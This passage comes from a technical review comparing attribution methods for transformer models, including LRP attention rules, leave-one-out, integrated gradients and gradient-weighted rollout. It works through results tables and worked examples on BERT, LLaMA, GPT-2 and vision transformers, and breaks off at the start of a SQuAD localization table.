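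Differences in the other rules are the explanation with the most direct evidence. On Llama-3.1, with the same reviews, changing the rule for gated layers turns the attention rule's effect from a small loss into the largest gain in the table. The gated-layer rule might also explain the loss on Gemma 2, but testing that would require trying both versions on that model. It doesn't explain why LLaMA 2 gained 22 percent on IMDB without any change to its gated layers, while Llama-3.1 lost 5 percent. Those two results come from different models and different tests. One test removes tokens from the whole input and records a logit, while the other removes tokens only from the review and records a probability.

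Sending credit through the softmax improves token rankings by a few percent in models without gated layers. In models with gated layers, it can improve them by a fifth to a third, most clearly when those layers also divide their credit evenly. These figures include any effect of halving the credit to the values.

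## Which rule agrees better with removing one token at a time?

On LLaMA 2, the full-softmax rule predicted the effect of cumulative deletions much better than the value-only rule, but it may not be better at predicting the effect of removing a single token. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* compares both rules with leave-one-out (LOO) scores. It finds that the value-only rule agrees better with LOO, and concludes that the softmax step is a major source of attribution error.

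### Results on two BERT classifiers

The experiment uses two versions of the 12-layer model BERT-base, one trained on short sentences from SST and the other on long reviews from IMDB. You et al. compute the LOO scores by masking one token at a time from attention. BERT has no gated layers, so the rule for gates, which complicated the comparison on LLaMA 2, does not apply.

| Dataset | Method | Correlation with LOO | Area between curves | LeRF area (higher is better) | MoRF area (lower is better) |
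|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | LOO | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.11 | 0.33 |
| SST | Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| SST | Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| SST | Full-softmax | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.05 |
| SST | Value-only | 0.52 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| IMDB | LOO | 1.00 | 3.14 | 2.20 | −0.94 |
| IMDB | Integrated gradients | 0.00 | −0.72 | 1.98 | 2.70 |
| IMDB | Attention rollout | 0.04 | 1.47 | 2.85 | 1.38 |
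| IMDB | Full-softmax | 0.25 | 6.36 | 3.72 | −2.64 |
| IMDB | Value-only | 0.26 | 6.75 | 3.73 | −3.02 |

The evidence for the value-only rule comes from SST, where its correlation with leave-one-out (LOO) scores is 0.52, compared with 0.22 for the full-softmax rule. On IMDB the two correlations differ by 0.01, and the paper gives no error bars. Both IMDB correlations are also low, since a correlation of 0.26 accounts for about 7 percent of the variation in LOO scores, while 0.52 accounts for 27 percent. Integrated gradients and attention rollout have almost no relation to LOO on either dataset.

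The value-only rule comes closer to LOO than the full-softmax rule on both SST and IMDB. The paper's introduction says it does worse in deletion tests in exchange, but this is true only on SST, where the full-softmax rule has a slightly larger area between curves. On IMDB the value-only rule has the larger area, and nearly all of its lead comes from the MoRF curve. The result on LLaMA 2 was the opposite, as the full-softmax rule did clearly better on IMDB reviews.

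### Why LOO does poorly in a deletion test

Agreement with LOO does not guarantee a good deletion score. Although LOO agrees perfectly with itself, both LRP rules have a larger area between curves than LOO on both datasets, narrowly on SST and by a factor of two on IMDB.

On SST, LOO should choose the best first token to remove in either direction, provided that both tests remove tokens in the same way. Removing its top token lowers the output at least as much as any other single removal, and removing its bottom token raises the output the most or lowers it the least. LOO's ranking becomes less reliable once other words have been removed. It still has the best LeRF area on SST, but its MoRF area is much worse than that of either LRP rule.

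To save computation on IMDB, You and colleagues also remove 16 neighboring tokens at a time for the curves, but single tokens for LOO. When a passage repeats its verdict several times, every token in it can have a small LOO score even though removing the whole passage has a large effect. This probably contributes to LOO's poor results on IMDB. Since the correlation there is based on single tokens and the area on groups of 16, a rule could also locate the important passages well and still misjudge the words within them.

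Single and grouped removals sometimes agree. In *AttriBoT*, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) developed ways to estimate LOO scores with less compute for language models with about 70 billion parameters. On questions that come with supporting paragraphs, the sum of the LOO scores of a paragraph's sentences had a correlation of 0.97 with the effect of removing the whole paragraph. In such tasks, a few sentences usually contain the facts that the answer depends on, and the rest of the text can't replace them. Film reviews have much more repetition, so a rule's closeness to LOO is a poorer guide to its deletion score on them.

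### Which layers make the difference

To locate the source of the disagreement, You and colleagues start with the full-softmax rule in all 12 layers, then switch a single layer, the first few layers or the last few to the value-only rule. The table shows some of these settings.

| Layers with the value-only rule | SST: correlation with LOO | SST: area between curves | IMDB: correlation with LOO | IMDB: area between curves |
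|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| 1 to 6 | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 6.37 |
| 1 to 9 | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 6.41 |
| 7 to 12 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.26 | 6.73 |
| 10 only | 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.25 | 6.49 |
| 11 only | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.21 | 6.55 |
| 2 to 12 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.26 | 6.76 |
| All | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

The paper concludes that bypassing the softmax helps most in the middle and late layers. The correlation with LOO clearly supports this on SST, where switching only the last six layers raises it slightly more than switching all of them, and switching only the first six adds just 0.07. On IMDB, the benefit comes from the early and middle layers. Switching the first nine layers gives the highest correlation, 0.30, and also switching the last three lowers it to 0.26.

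The two measures also conflict in those last layers. On IMDB, switching layer 11 alone lowers the correlation with LOO from 0.25 to 0.21 but raises the area from 6.36 to 6.55. The conflict is more general on SST, where the correlation rises steadily and the area tends to shrink as the value-only rule is applied to more layers, from the first alone to all 12. Across those 12 settings, the two measures correlate at −0.70.

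The SST results also show that the 0.04 gap in area between the two rules means little. With the value-only rule in layers 2 to 12, the area is 0.98. Using that rule in layer 1 as well lowers the area to 0.79 and leaves the correlation with LOO at 0.52. Changing the rule in one layer therefore changes the area by almost five times the gap between the two complete rules. The mixed setting outscores both complete rules on SST, but it is the best of many settings on the same data, so part of its lead may be luck.

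None of these tests isolates the effect of the softmax. The full-softmax rule gives the values only half of the credit, so switching a layer to the value-only rule also gives them the other half. The paper acknowledges that the gap between the rules includes this effect. In the mixed settings, the credit to the values is halved in only some layers, which changes how much credit each layer passes back through attention relative to its residual connection.

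### Two explanations for the softmax error

You et al. explain the gap by their two objections to the softmax rule, that it treats uniform attention as evidence and that it relies on a linear approximation. They expect the approximation to fail badly when scores are large but similar, because attention then looks flat even though removing one token could change it a lot. The paper reports flatter attention in several middle and late layers, which would fit either explanation.

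If both scores in the two-token example are zero and the values stay at 4 and 2, each token has a weight of 0.5 and the output is 3. Masking token 1 lowers the output to 2, and masking token 2 raises it to 4, so the LOO scores are 1 and −1. The value-only rule gives the tokens 2 and 1, and the full-softmax rule gives them 1 and 0.5. Both rules give token 2 positive credit for its share of the default average, even though the output would be higher without it. Both therefore wrongly treat uniform attention as evidence, so this fault can't explain why one of them agrees with LOO better.

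The linear approximation does separate them. Suppose both keys, and therefore both scores, are −4. The weights, the output, the LOO scores and the value-only result stay the same. Under the full-softmax rule, the values still get 1 and 0.5, but the keys now get −0.5 and 0.5. The totals are 0.5 for token 1 and 1 for token 2, which reverses the LOO order. If both scores were 4, the totals would be 1.5 and 0, which matches the LOO order. Whether the full-softmax rule agrees with LOO can therefore depend on a shared offset that has no effect on the model.

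The approximation can be far off in the same head. When both scores are 4, setting one key to zero lowers that token's weight from 0.5 to about 0.02. The derivative of the weight is 0.25, so a linear estimate for a drop of 4 in the score gives a new weight of −0.5, even though a weight can't be negative. This confirms that the second explanation describes a real mechanism, but not how much of the gap on SST comes from it. The paper doesn't measure how often BERT's heads are in this state, or correct the approximation while keeping the rest of the rule.

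### Regrouping a product changes the attributions

The paper's other objection to the full-softmax rule concerns implementation invariance, the requirement that two networks computing the same function receive the same attributions. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan had already shown that an older version of LRP violates this requirement, and You et al. prove that the equal split in the full-softmax rule does too.

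Their proof uses $y = x_1 x_2 x_3$ at $x_1 = 2$, $x_2 = 3$ and $x_3 = 4$, where the output is 24. If a program computes this as $(x_1 x_2)x_3$, the rule splits 24 equally between the product $x_1 x_2$ and $x_3$. It then splits the product's 12 equally, so $x_1$ and $x_2$ get 6 each and $x_3$ gets 12. If the program computes $x_1(x_2 x_3)$ instead, $x_1$ gets 12 and the other two get 6 each. The table also lists integrated gradients from a baseline of zero and the LOO scores, neither of which depends on the grouping.

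| Attribution | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split, $(x_1 x_2)x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Equal split, $x_1(x_2 x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Integrated gradients | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| LOO | 24 | 24 | 24 |

Ordinary attention applies a softmax between the two matrix products, so a program can't regroup them. Some models use linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, so a program can compute $(QK^\top)V$ as $Q(K^\top V)$ and get the same result. The equal split gives half the credit to the values and a quarter each to the queries and keys under the first grouping, but half to the queries and a quarter each to the keys and values under the second.

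To see how much this matters in practice, You et al. trained a small linear-attention model on MNIST's handwritten digits, shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels. It classifies about 85 percent of them correctly. They then computed the model both ways, with identical weights, and compared the attributions.

| Method | Correlation between the two groupings | Correlation with LOO, $(QK^\top)V$ and $Q(K^\top V)$ |
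|---|---|---|
| LOO | 1.00 | 1.00 and 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | −0.37 and −0.37 |
| Full-softmax rule (equal split only) | 0.79 | 0.07 and −0.07 |

The full-softmax rule depends on the grouping, as the proof implies, but its two versions resemble each other far more than either resembles LOO. Choosing a standard grouping would therefore not make the rule agree with LOO. Integrated gradients passes the invariance test perfectly but still tends to disagree with LOO about which pixels matter. The paper concludes that invariance is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful attribution. The experiment supports the claim that it is not sufficient, but whether it is necessary still depends on the purpose of the explanation.

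Redundancy could explain a negative correlation like this one. In the film review that contained "superb", "excellent" and "fun", the LOO scores were 0, 0 and 1. If the model computes its response to the first two words, a and b, as $4(a + b - ab)$, integrated gradients from zero gives the three words 2, 2 and 1, and the correlation with LOO is −1. Neighboring pixels in a digit often carry the same information, as "superb" and "excellent" do in the review. The preprocessing could also matter, because the paper rescales each attribution map to sum to one before computing correlations, and dividing by a negative total would reverse every sign in the map.

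The MNIST comparison leaves out the value-only rule, which would give the same result under both groupings because the output is linear in the values either way. Implementation invariance is still not a reason to prefer this rule, because it fails that requirement in another way. In the product of three numbers, it gives all 24 units to whichever factor the network uses as the value, so two networks that compute the same product with different factors as the value would get different attributions.

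### Does closer to LOO mean more faithful?

LOO is a useful reference because each score directly measures the effect of a removal and depends only on the model's behavior. In a linear network without biases, LRP and LOO give identical results, so it makes sense to check how much they differ in a transformer. If faithfulness means predicting what happens when one word is missing, LOO is correct by definition, and the value-only rule is the more faithful of the two rules on SST.

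This doesn't carry over to faithfulness in a broader sense. In the film review, an attribution that credited both "superb" and "excellent" would agree less with LOO. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which removes unneeded passages from a language model's input, documents a case in which redundancy makes LOO fail. It found LOO reasonable when computation is limited, but less accurate and less robust than Shapley values.

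Agreement with LOO also doesn't show that the query-key path is unimportant. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) distinguishes removal tests that recompute attention after each removal from tests that keep the original attention weights. The LOO scores for BERT recompute attention, so they include a token's influence on where attention goes. Surprisingly, a rule that gives no credit for that influence matches them better. This is probably because the full-softmax rule estimates the influence poorly on SST, or because halving the values' credit lowers agreement, rather than because the influence is absent.

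You et al. acknowledge that their evidence comes from a toy product, BERT and a simple linear-attention model, and that they don't compare all the available LRP rules or gradient methods. They also note that masking tokens may produce inputs unlike anything the model saw in training. They don't offer a corrected rule, but they suggest that LRP could treat a larger part of the attention block as a single unit, which might avoid both the grouping problem and the errors from the softmax step.

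### Evidence from larger models

No published study seems to have repeated the LOO comparison of the two rules on a larger language model. The closest is the masking test by Tan and colleagues, which is almost a test of single tokens because it took two removals or fewer on average with either rule. It slightly favors the full-softmax rule, which did worse on SST. But the correlation with LOO covers every token in the text, while the masking test covers only the top of the ranking.

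Results on internal components suggest that the BERT findings may not hold for larger models. Jafari and colleagues compared their LRP-based estimates with the effects of replacing one component at a time. The correlation for the residual stream was 0.92 in Qwen2-0.5B but only 0.55 in Qwen2-7B, and for feed-forward outputs it fell from 0.98 to 0.62. Their method uses the ordinary gradient in attention, so these correlations aren't evidence for either rule over the other, but they do show that agreement with single replacements can be much weaker in a larger model from the same family.

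The near-zero result for rollout seems to hold in larger models. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) removed single sentences from yes-or-no questions with an accompanying passage and tested whether attention in one language model predicts the effects in another. Between open models, rollout accounted for a median of 0.3 percent of the variation in those effects. The switch between models is probably not the main reason for this low figure, because the LOO effects in one model accounted for a median of 40 percent of the variation in another's.

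The poor result for integrated gradients on BERT, by contrast, is not universal. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) trained a small module to edit a model's hidden vectors so that the model responds as if a suggestion in the prompt were absent, or present. They used integrated gradients to attribute the result to the edits at individual positions, then removed edits one at a time. The median rank correlation between an edit's attribution and the effect of removing it was 0.58 in Gemma-4-E4B and 0.68 in a DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters. Using only the size of each edit instead of its attribution gave correlations of 0.36 and 0.53.

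This test was easier in two ways. For each response, Im and colleagues compared the five edits with the largest attributions to five random ones, which makes a clear contrast more likely. The path for integrated gradients also began with all edits at zero, and removing an edit set it to zero too. Masking a token in BERT doesn't match the start of a path through its embeddings in this way, which may partly explain the near-zero correlations there.

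## How do gradient-weighted rollout and integrated gradients compare?

In tests by Achtibat and colleagues, gradient-weighted rollout beat integrated gradients (IG) on all three vision transformers and both text tasks. IG covers both the value path and the query-key path, unlike attention rollout, so covering more paths doesn't guarantee a better deletion score. The scores below are areas between curves, so higher is better and a random order scores about zero.

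| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | ViT-L/32 | IMDB | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| IG | 1.54 | 0.96 | 1.45 | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| Attention rollout | 1.31 | 1.41 | 1.90 | −0.64 | −3.49 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 2.60 | 2.86 | 2.69 | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| Value-only (epsilon rule) | 2.53 | 4.96 | 4.07 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| Full-softmax (gamma rule on images) | 6.19 | 7.17 | 6.06 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

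Gradient-weighted rollout and the value-only rule practically tie on ViT-B/16 and IMDB, where their scores differ by less than two standard errors. The value-only rule wins clearly on the two larger vision transformers, and when combined with the gamma rule, it wins on all three vision transformers. Gradient-weighted rollout wins clearly on Wikipedia, 9.79 to 7.85.

The gated feed-forward layers may explain the Wikipedia result. The value-only baseline's rule for these layers did worse than an even split in the LLaMA 2 ablation. Gradient-weighted rollout doesn't pass token credit through the gates, so a poor gate rule hurts it less. It scores slightly higher than the full-softmax attention rule does with the baseline's gate rule (9.49). Achtibat and colleagues dropped the Wikipedia texts on which gradient-weighted rollout returned undefined numbers, which slightly weakens the comparison.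 The standard error for gradient-weighted rollout is close to that of the other methods, which suggests that they dropped few texts.

On images, rollout has a handicap unrelated to attention. It produces one number per patch, while this test removes single pixels, so a rollout map for ViT-B/16 does not rank the 256 pixels within a patch.

### What the gradient adds to rollout

Plain rollout's negative scores on LLaMA 2 mean that removing the tokens it ranked highest did less damage than removing those it ranked lowest. Rollout's bias toward the earliest tokens, which Abnar and Zuidema warned about, could cause this. In a left-to-right model, the first position can attend only to itself, so any weight that reaches it in the matrix product stays there.

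Suppose a text has three tokens and each position attends equally to every token available to it. After one layer, rollout from the last position gives a weight of 0.67 to the last token and 0.17 to each of the others. After 32 layers, the depth of LLaMA 2-7B, the first token has more than 99.9 percent of the total weight, and the second has about 85 times as much as the third. Rollout would therefore rank the last few words of a text near the bottom, even though they usually matter a great deal for the next word.

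Results from Jantsch and colleagues on short factual prompts fit this explanation. When they removed rollout's top tokens from prompts for Llama-3.1-8B, the right answer's probability was about the same as after random removals (13.3 compared with 14.2). But when they kept only those top tokens, its probability was much lower than when they kept random ones (15.7 compared with 22.8). A ranking that puts the end of the prompt last would produce this pattern.

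Multiplying by the gradient reduces the problem because it removes heads that have no effect on the output. Suppose one head puts a weight of 0.9 on "Lima", and the value there adds 4 to the logit per unit of weight. Another head puts 0.95 on the opening word, "Anna", whose value in that head doesn't affect the logit. Averaging the two heads gives "Anna" 0.475 and "Lima" 0.45, so plain rollout ranks "Anna" first. With gradient weighting, the averages are 1.8 for "Lima" and 0 for "Anna".

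Han, Lee and Lee (2025), in *Contrast-CAT*, measured how much the gradient makes the map class-specific. Using BERT text classifiers, they ranked the words of each text for two different classes and correlated the rankings. The two rankings had a correlation of 1.00 on all four datasets for plain rollout, and between 0.06 and 0.34 for the earlier form of gradient-weighted rollout, which uses LRP relevances as well as gradients.

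That form also did better in their deletion tests. Han and colleagues report the average drop in class probability separately for the MoRF and LeRF orders, and subtracting one from the other gives an area between curves. The gradient-weighted form scores higher on all five datasets, with scores between 0.22 and 0.41, compared with −0.04 to 0.21 for plain rollout. They also test GPT-2 and Llama-2, but the Llama-2 scores for rollout and raw attention are identical to three decimals on every dataset, so those results can't distinguish the two methods.

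The paper's tables also include attention times its gradient with the negative products left in, which scores between −0.57 and −0.65 on the four main datasets. Scores that far below zero mean that the ranking is almost perfectly backwards. Reversing it would give scores between 0.57 and 0.65, about as good as those of the paper's new method. A flipped sign in the code would produce exactly this result, so the negative scores are poor evidence that discarding negative products improves gradient weighting.

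The new method's lead also calls for caution, because most of it depends on a selection step. The method compares a text's internal activations with those of texts from other classes, makes 30 maps, and keeps only those that do well in a deletion test. Without that selection, its average MoRF score falls from 0.70 to 0.56, compared with 0.53 for the best competing method.

### What rollout still leaves out

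Gradient-weighted rollout discards negative products, so a word that strongly opposes the prediction gets a relevance near zero. The pruning test by Ali and colleagues starts with the smallest absolute relevances and removes such a word early, which changes the logits. This may be why gradient weighting increased rollout's pruning error on IMDB, even though it improved the activation score.

Both versions also build their maps from attention matrices alone, although feed-forward layers can amplify or erase what a position holds. Achtibat and colleagues add that language models store much of their factual knowledge in these layers. The gradient reflects the feed-forward layers after a given attention block, but the matrix product still treats each token's share as unchanged by earlier ones.

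*Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence about how much plain rollout loses by ignoring the value vectors. The researchers studied Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads an image and a question and writes out its reasoning before answering. Their tests remove or restore input tokens in order of relevance and record the probability of the original response, averaged over its tokens. One version ranks only image patches, and another ranks patches and words together.

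Across six benchmarks and both versions, the full-softmax rule had a better deletion score than plain rollout in all 12 comparisons and a better insertion score in nine. Rollout scored better on insertion in the other three, all with images alone. The full-softmax rule also led in all 12 on insertion minus deletion, which corresponds to the area between the curves, though its average lead with images alone was modest (0.21 to 0.17).

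Yuan and colleagues also propose VTRACE, which resembles rollout but also uses the value vectors. It first subtracts the average value vector of all image tokens or all text tokens, leaving only what is specific to each token. It then multiplies each attention weight by how closely the source token's value vector aligns with the change the attention block makes at the receiving token. Finally, it adds up the routes from the input to the response, including those that pass through the written reasoning. Like rollout, it gives queries and keys no credit for setting the attention weights.

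VTRACE scores about 0.30 with images alone, well above the full-softmax rule. Most of that lead comes from the routes through the reasoning; without them, it scores about 0.22. Even so, a method that adds values to the attention weights can match the full-softmax rule on this model without following the query-key path or computing a gradient.

### Why integrated gradients is so uneven

IG does far better on some models than on others. The table shows recovery minus disruption in the tests by Jantsch and colleagues, where higher is better. "Mean attention" is the average attention weight from the last position to each token, with no multiplication across layers. The last column is their method at its default setting, which is equivalent to the full-softmax rule.

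| Model | Task | Random | Rollout | IG | Mean attention | Default LTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Facts | 8.6 | 2.5 | 14.6 | 19.2 | 28.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SQuAD | 1.8 | 28.9 | 61.6 | 72.4 | 74.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | IMDB | 1.5 | 7.1 | 11.1 | 11.5 | 30.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | Facts | 7.5 | 0.7 | 13.7 | 19.1 | 28.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | SQuAD | 1.3 | 4.7 | 16.2 | 27.9 | 32.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | IMDB | −1.2 | −27.8 | 15.9 | 31.9 | 26.3 |
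| Mistral-7B | Facts | 6.7 | 0.7 | 28.4 | 23.7 | 36.1 |
| Mistral-7B | SQuAD | 0.1 | 28.9 | 47.3 | 55.2 | 62.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | Facts | 8.1 | −3.5 | 8.6 | 12.9 | 15.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | SQuAD | 1.1 | 22.3 | 8.6 | 79.9 | 81.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Facts | 9.8 | −8.3 | 9.1 | 21.0 | 31.0 |

On SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, IG reaches 82 percent of the default LTP score on Llama-3.1-8B but only 10 percent on Qwen3-4B. On factual prompts, IG ranks second to LTP among the methods in the table on Mistral, but does no better than a random order on either Qwen model. Mean attention, a much cruder method, beats IG in 10 of the 11 rows. Mean attention does especially well on SQuAD, where the model can often copy its answer from one place in the paragraph and attention at the last position may point directly to that place.

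In theory, IG accounts for attention completely. In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over a limited number of steps, and normalization layers make that sum unreliable. RMSNorm divides a vector by its root mean square, after adding a small constant such as $10^{-6}$ to the mean square to prevent division by zero. Suppose an embedding has a root mean square of 1. At the point on the path where IG has scaled it by $\alpha$, the normalized vector has the size

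$$n(\alpha) = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\alpha^2 + 10^{-6}}} .$$

This reaches 99 percent of its final value at $\alpha = 0.007$. Achtibat and colleagues ran IG with 20 steps, so their first step, at $\alpha = 0.05$, comes after almost all the change has happened. For this one layer, 20 steps would recover about 0.05 percent of the change, and 300 steps about 10 percent. The change is more gradual with smaller embeddings. At a root mean square of 0.02, the same 20 steps recover 51 percent.

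Residual connections reduce the problem, because part of each embedding reaches later layers without passing through the first normalization. But tokens whose embeddings differ in size still lose different amounts, which can change their ranking and therefore the deletion score. Models differ in the scale of their embeddings, which might explain why IG works on Mistral and fails on Qwen, though Jantsch and colleagues don't test this.

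Saturated attention makes the step count matter even more. Queries and keys come from normalized vectors, so a first-layer head that attends almost entirely to "Lima" does so along nearly the whole integration path. Its weights change from even to selective only in a short stretch next to the baseline. If the steps miss that stretch, IG gives the query-key path almost no credit, although the exact integral would include that credit. IG handled saturation well in the two-token example because that example has no normalization.

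IG gives no credit to an image pixel that already equals the baseline value, however much the classifier relies on it. A deletion test that replaces pixels with the same value can't detect this error, because replacing that pixel changes nothing. For text, even when IG and the deletion test both use zero embeddings, they run the model on different inputs. IG scales all the token embeddings together, while the test zeroes some and leaves the rest unchanged.

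Noise adds to these problems. Achtibat and colleagues attribute the weak scores of gradient methods to gradient shattering, in which a deep network's gradients vary erratically between nearby inputs. Averaging over IG's 20 steps would shrink the errors by a factor of about 4.5 if they were independent. IG improves on gradient times input in most tests, raising the score from 0.18 to 4.05 on Wikipedia, but on ViT-L/16 it lowers the score from 1.20 to 0.96. IG might have done better with more steps or another baseline, since Achtibat and colleagues tuned rollout's settings on images but left IG at its default.

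### Which orderings hold up

Scores from different tests aren't comparable, but the order in which each test ranks two methods is. The next table shows how often each order occurs.

| Ordering | Tests that agree | Tests that disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted rollout above plain rollout | Achtibat and colleagues, 5 of 5; Han and colleagues, 5 of 5; Ali and colleagues, average activation score | Ali and colleagues, pruning on IMDB |
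| Full-softmax rule above plain rollout | Achtibat and colleagues, 5 of 5; Jantsch and colleagues, 11 of 11; Yuan and colleagues, 12 of 12; You and colleagues, 2 of 2 | None |
| IG above gradient times input | Achtibat and colleagues, 4 of 5; Jantsch and colleagues, 11 of 11 | Achtibat and colleagues, ViT-L/16 |
| IG above plain rollout | Achtibat and colleagues, 3 of 5; Jantsch and colleagues, 10 of 11 | Achtibat and colleagues, ViT-L/16 and ViT-L/32; Jantsch and colleagues, Qwen3-4B on SQuAD; You and colleagues, 2 of 2 |
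| Value-only rule above gradient-weighted rollout | Ali and colleagues, average activation score; Achtibat and colleagues, ViT-L/16 and ViT-L/32 | Achtibat and colleagues, Wikipedia |
| Gradient times input above gradient-weighted rollout | Ali and colleagues, average activation score | Achtibat and colleagues, 5 of 5 |

The full-softmax rule beats plain rollout in every test, and gradient weighting almost always improves rollout. IG usually beats rollout on left-to-right language models, where rollout's attributions shift toward the first tokens, but it loses on the BERT classifiers and on two of the three vision transformers.

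The complete reversal in the last row may be due to model depth. The graph models that Ali and colleagues tested have two layers, while LLaMA 2-7B has 32, so gradient noise can build up over far more layers. Gradient-weighted rollout also uses gradients, but it averages over heads and discards negative products, which could suppress some of the noise.

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* reports that rollout's rank can also change with the dataset and the removal operator. The paper trained four image classifiers to recognize defect patterns on semiconductor wafers and paired each with a method suited to its structure. It used rollout for a small vision transformer and Grad-CAM, which weights a network's late feature maps by their gradients, for the other three. When the test replaced pixels with zeros, rollout had a MoRF area of 0.211, compared with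 0.432 to 0.525 for the Grad-CAM pairings (lower is better). When the test blurred pixels instead, the order reversed. Based on an exploratory study of photographs of manufactured products, the paper concludes that the results also depend on the dataset and task.

Each pairing combines a different model with a different method, so the gap on the wafers doesn't measure the quality of rollout alone. As a control, the paper applied RISE, which covers random parts of an image and records the model's confidence, to all four classifiers. With RISE, the areas fell to about 0.1 for every model. This suggests that the gap came mostly from the explanation methods. It also suggests that rollout missed many of the pixels that mattered most, even though it was the best of the paired methods under zero replacement.

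## What do tests with a known answer show?

In a known-answer test, a researcher marks in advance the tokens that the model should have used, and the score measures how much of the attribution lands on them. The localization scores for ViT-B/16 used the object's pixels as the marked region. In text, the marked tokens are usually the subject of a verb or the answer to a question. Because these tests remove nothing, they avoid a problem with deletion scores, which depend on how the test removes tokens. Even blurring pixels instead of blacking them out can reverse a ranking based on deletion.

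### Scoring an attribution against marked tokens

A language model that has read "The keys to the cabinet" should continue with "are", because the subject is "keys". Suppose a method explains the choice of "are" with relevances of 4 for "The", 3 for "keys", 1 for "to", 0 for "the" and −1 for "cabinet". If only "keys" is marked, the common metrics give these scores:

| Metric | What it measures | Score |
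|---|---|---|
| Pointing game, top $k$ | Whether a marked token is among the $k$ most relevant | 0 for $k=1$, 1 for $k=2$ |
| Mean reciprocal rank | One divided by the rank of the best-placed marked token, averaged over texts | 1/2 |
| Relevance mass accuracy | Share of all positive relevance that falls on marked tokens | 3/8 |
| Intersection over union (IoU) | Tokens both marked and positive, divided by tokens that are either | 1/3 |

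The pointing game with $k=1$ is also called top-1 accuracy. The first two metrics depend only on the ranking, and IoU depends only on which relevances are positive. If the relevance of "The" rose from 4 to 40, relevance mass would fall to 0.07 and the other scores would stay the same.

### Subject-verb agreement

Arras and colleagues ran this kind of test on about 29,000 sentences from Wikipedia. Each sentence has one to four nouns like "cabinet" between the subject and the verb. These nouns all differ in number from the subject, so a model that relied on the nearest noun would choose the wrong verb form. The attributions explain a contrastive logit, the logit of the predicted verb form minus that of the other form, so words that support both forms equally cancel out. For each of the six models, the scores cover only the sentences it got right, which were 92 to 97 percent of the total.

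The comparison includes ALTI-Logit, which Ferrando and colleagues introduced in 2023. It splits the final logit into contributions from each attention block and feed-forward block, then traces the attention contributions back to the input tokens. It treats attention weights and LayerNorm's standard deviation as constants, as the value-only rule does, but unlike that rule it doesn't trace the feed-forward contributions back to other tokens. The table gives mean reciprocal ranks. ALTI-Logit has no version for BERT.

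| Method | BERT-base | BERT-large | GPT2-small | GPT2-XL | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.360 | 0.360 | 0.326 | 0.326 |
| Gradient times input | 0.316 | 0.249 | 0.353 | 0.408 | 0.407 | 0.413 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.718 | 0.551 | 0.551 | 0.546 | 0.366 | 0.311 |
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 0.808 | 0.852 | 0.623 | 0.557 |
| Value-only | 0.637 | 0.521 | 0.706 | 0.754 | 0.533 | 0.622 |
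| Full-softmax | 0.705 | 0.580 | 0.634 | 0.658 | 0.814 | 0.764 |

The full-softmax rule beats the value-only rule on BERT and Llama but loses to it on GPT-2, where ALTI-Logit beats both. On each of the six models, the top-2 pointing game and relevance mass rank the two LRP rules in the same order as mean reciprocal rank does. Chance can't explain the reversal either, because with this many sentences the standard error of a mean reciprocal rank is at most about 0.003.

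Arras and colleagues write that they don't yet understand why the results differ between model families, since most of the models' components are similar. Llama's gated feed-forward layers may explain part of its large gap, because AttnLRP also splits credit at the multiplications in those layers. But the two rules still rank in opposite orders on BERT and GPT-2, neither of which has gated layers.

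Special tokens might be a better explanation. The software adds a marker at the start of each Llama input and at both ends of each BERT input, but GPT-2 inputs normally have none. In the LLaMA 2 example about Mount Everest, the value-only rule assigned a lot of relevance to the opening marker, and Arras and colleagues found the same with ALTI-Logit on Llama-3.2-1B. If the marker often ranks first, the subject often can't rank higher than second.

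The published scores fit this pattern. On Llama-3.2-1B, the value-only rule places the subject among the top two tokens in 69 percent of sentences. Its mean reciprocal rank is only 0.533, so the subject can come first in at most 38 percent of sentences and must come second in at least 31 percent. On GPT2-small, by the same calculation, the subject comes first in at least about half of the sentences. This doesn't prove that the marker ranks first, but rescoring the attributions without the markers would be an easy check.

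Arras and colleagues also used per-token accuracy, a metric based on the assumption that every marked token should have positive relevance and every other token zero or negative relevance. By this metric, ALTI-Logit and both LRP rules did worse than random numbers on every model. They conclude that the assumption is wrong. In practice, many words outside the subject get some positive relevance.

### Finding the answer to a question

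Achtibat and colleagues used SQuAD v2, a dataset of questions about short passages in which people have marked the answers. They tested two models, Flan-T5-XL and Mixtral 8x7b, and kept only the questions that each model answered correctly. Flan-T5-XL processes the passage with one transformer stack and generates the answer with another. Mixtral 8x7b is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has several feed-forward blocks called experts. For each token, a router selects a few experts and weights their outputs with a softmax.

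| Method | Mixtral top-1 | Mixtral IoU | Flan-T5 top-1 | Flan-T5 IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
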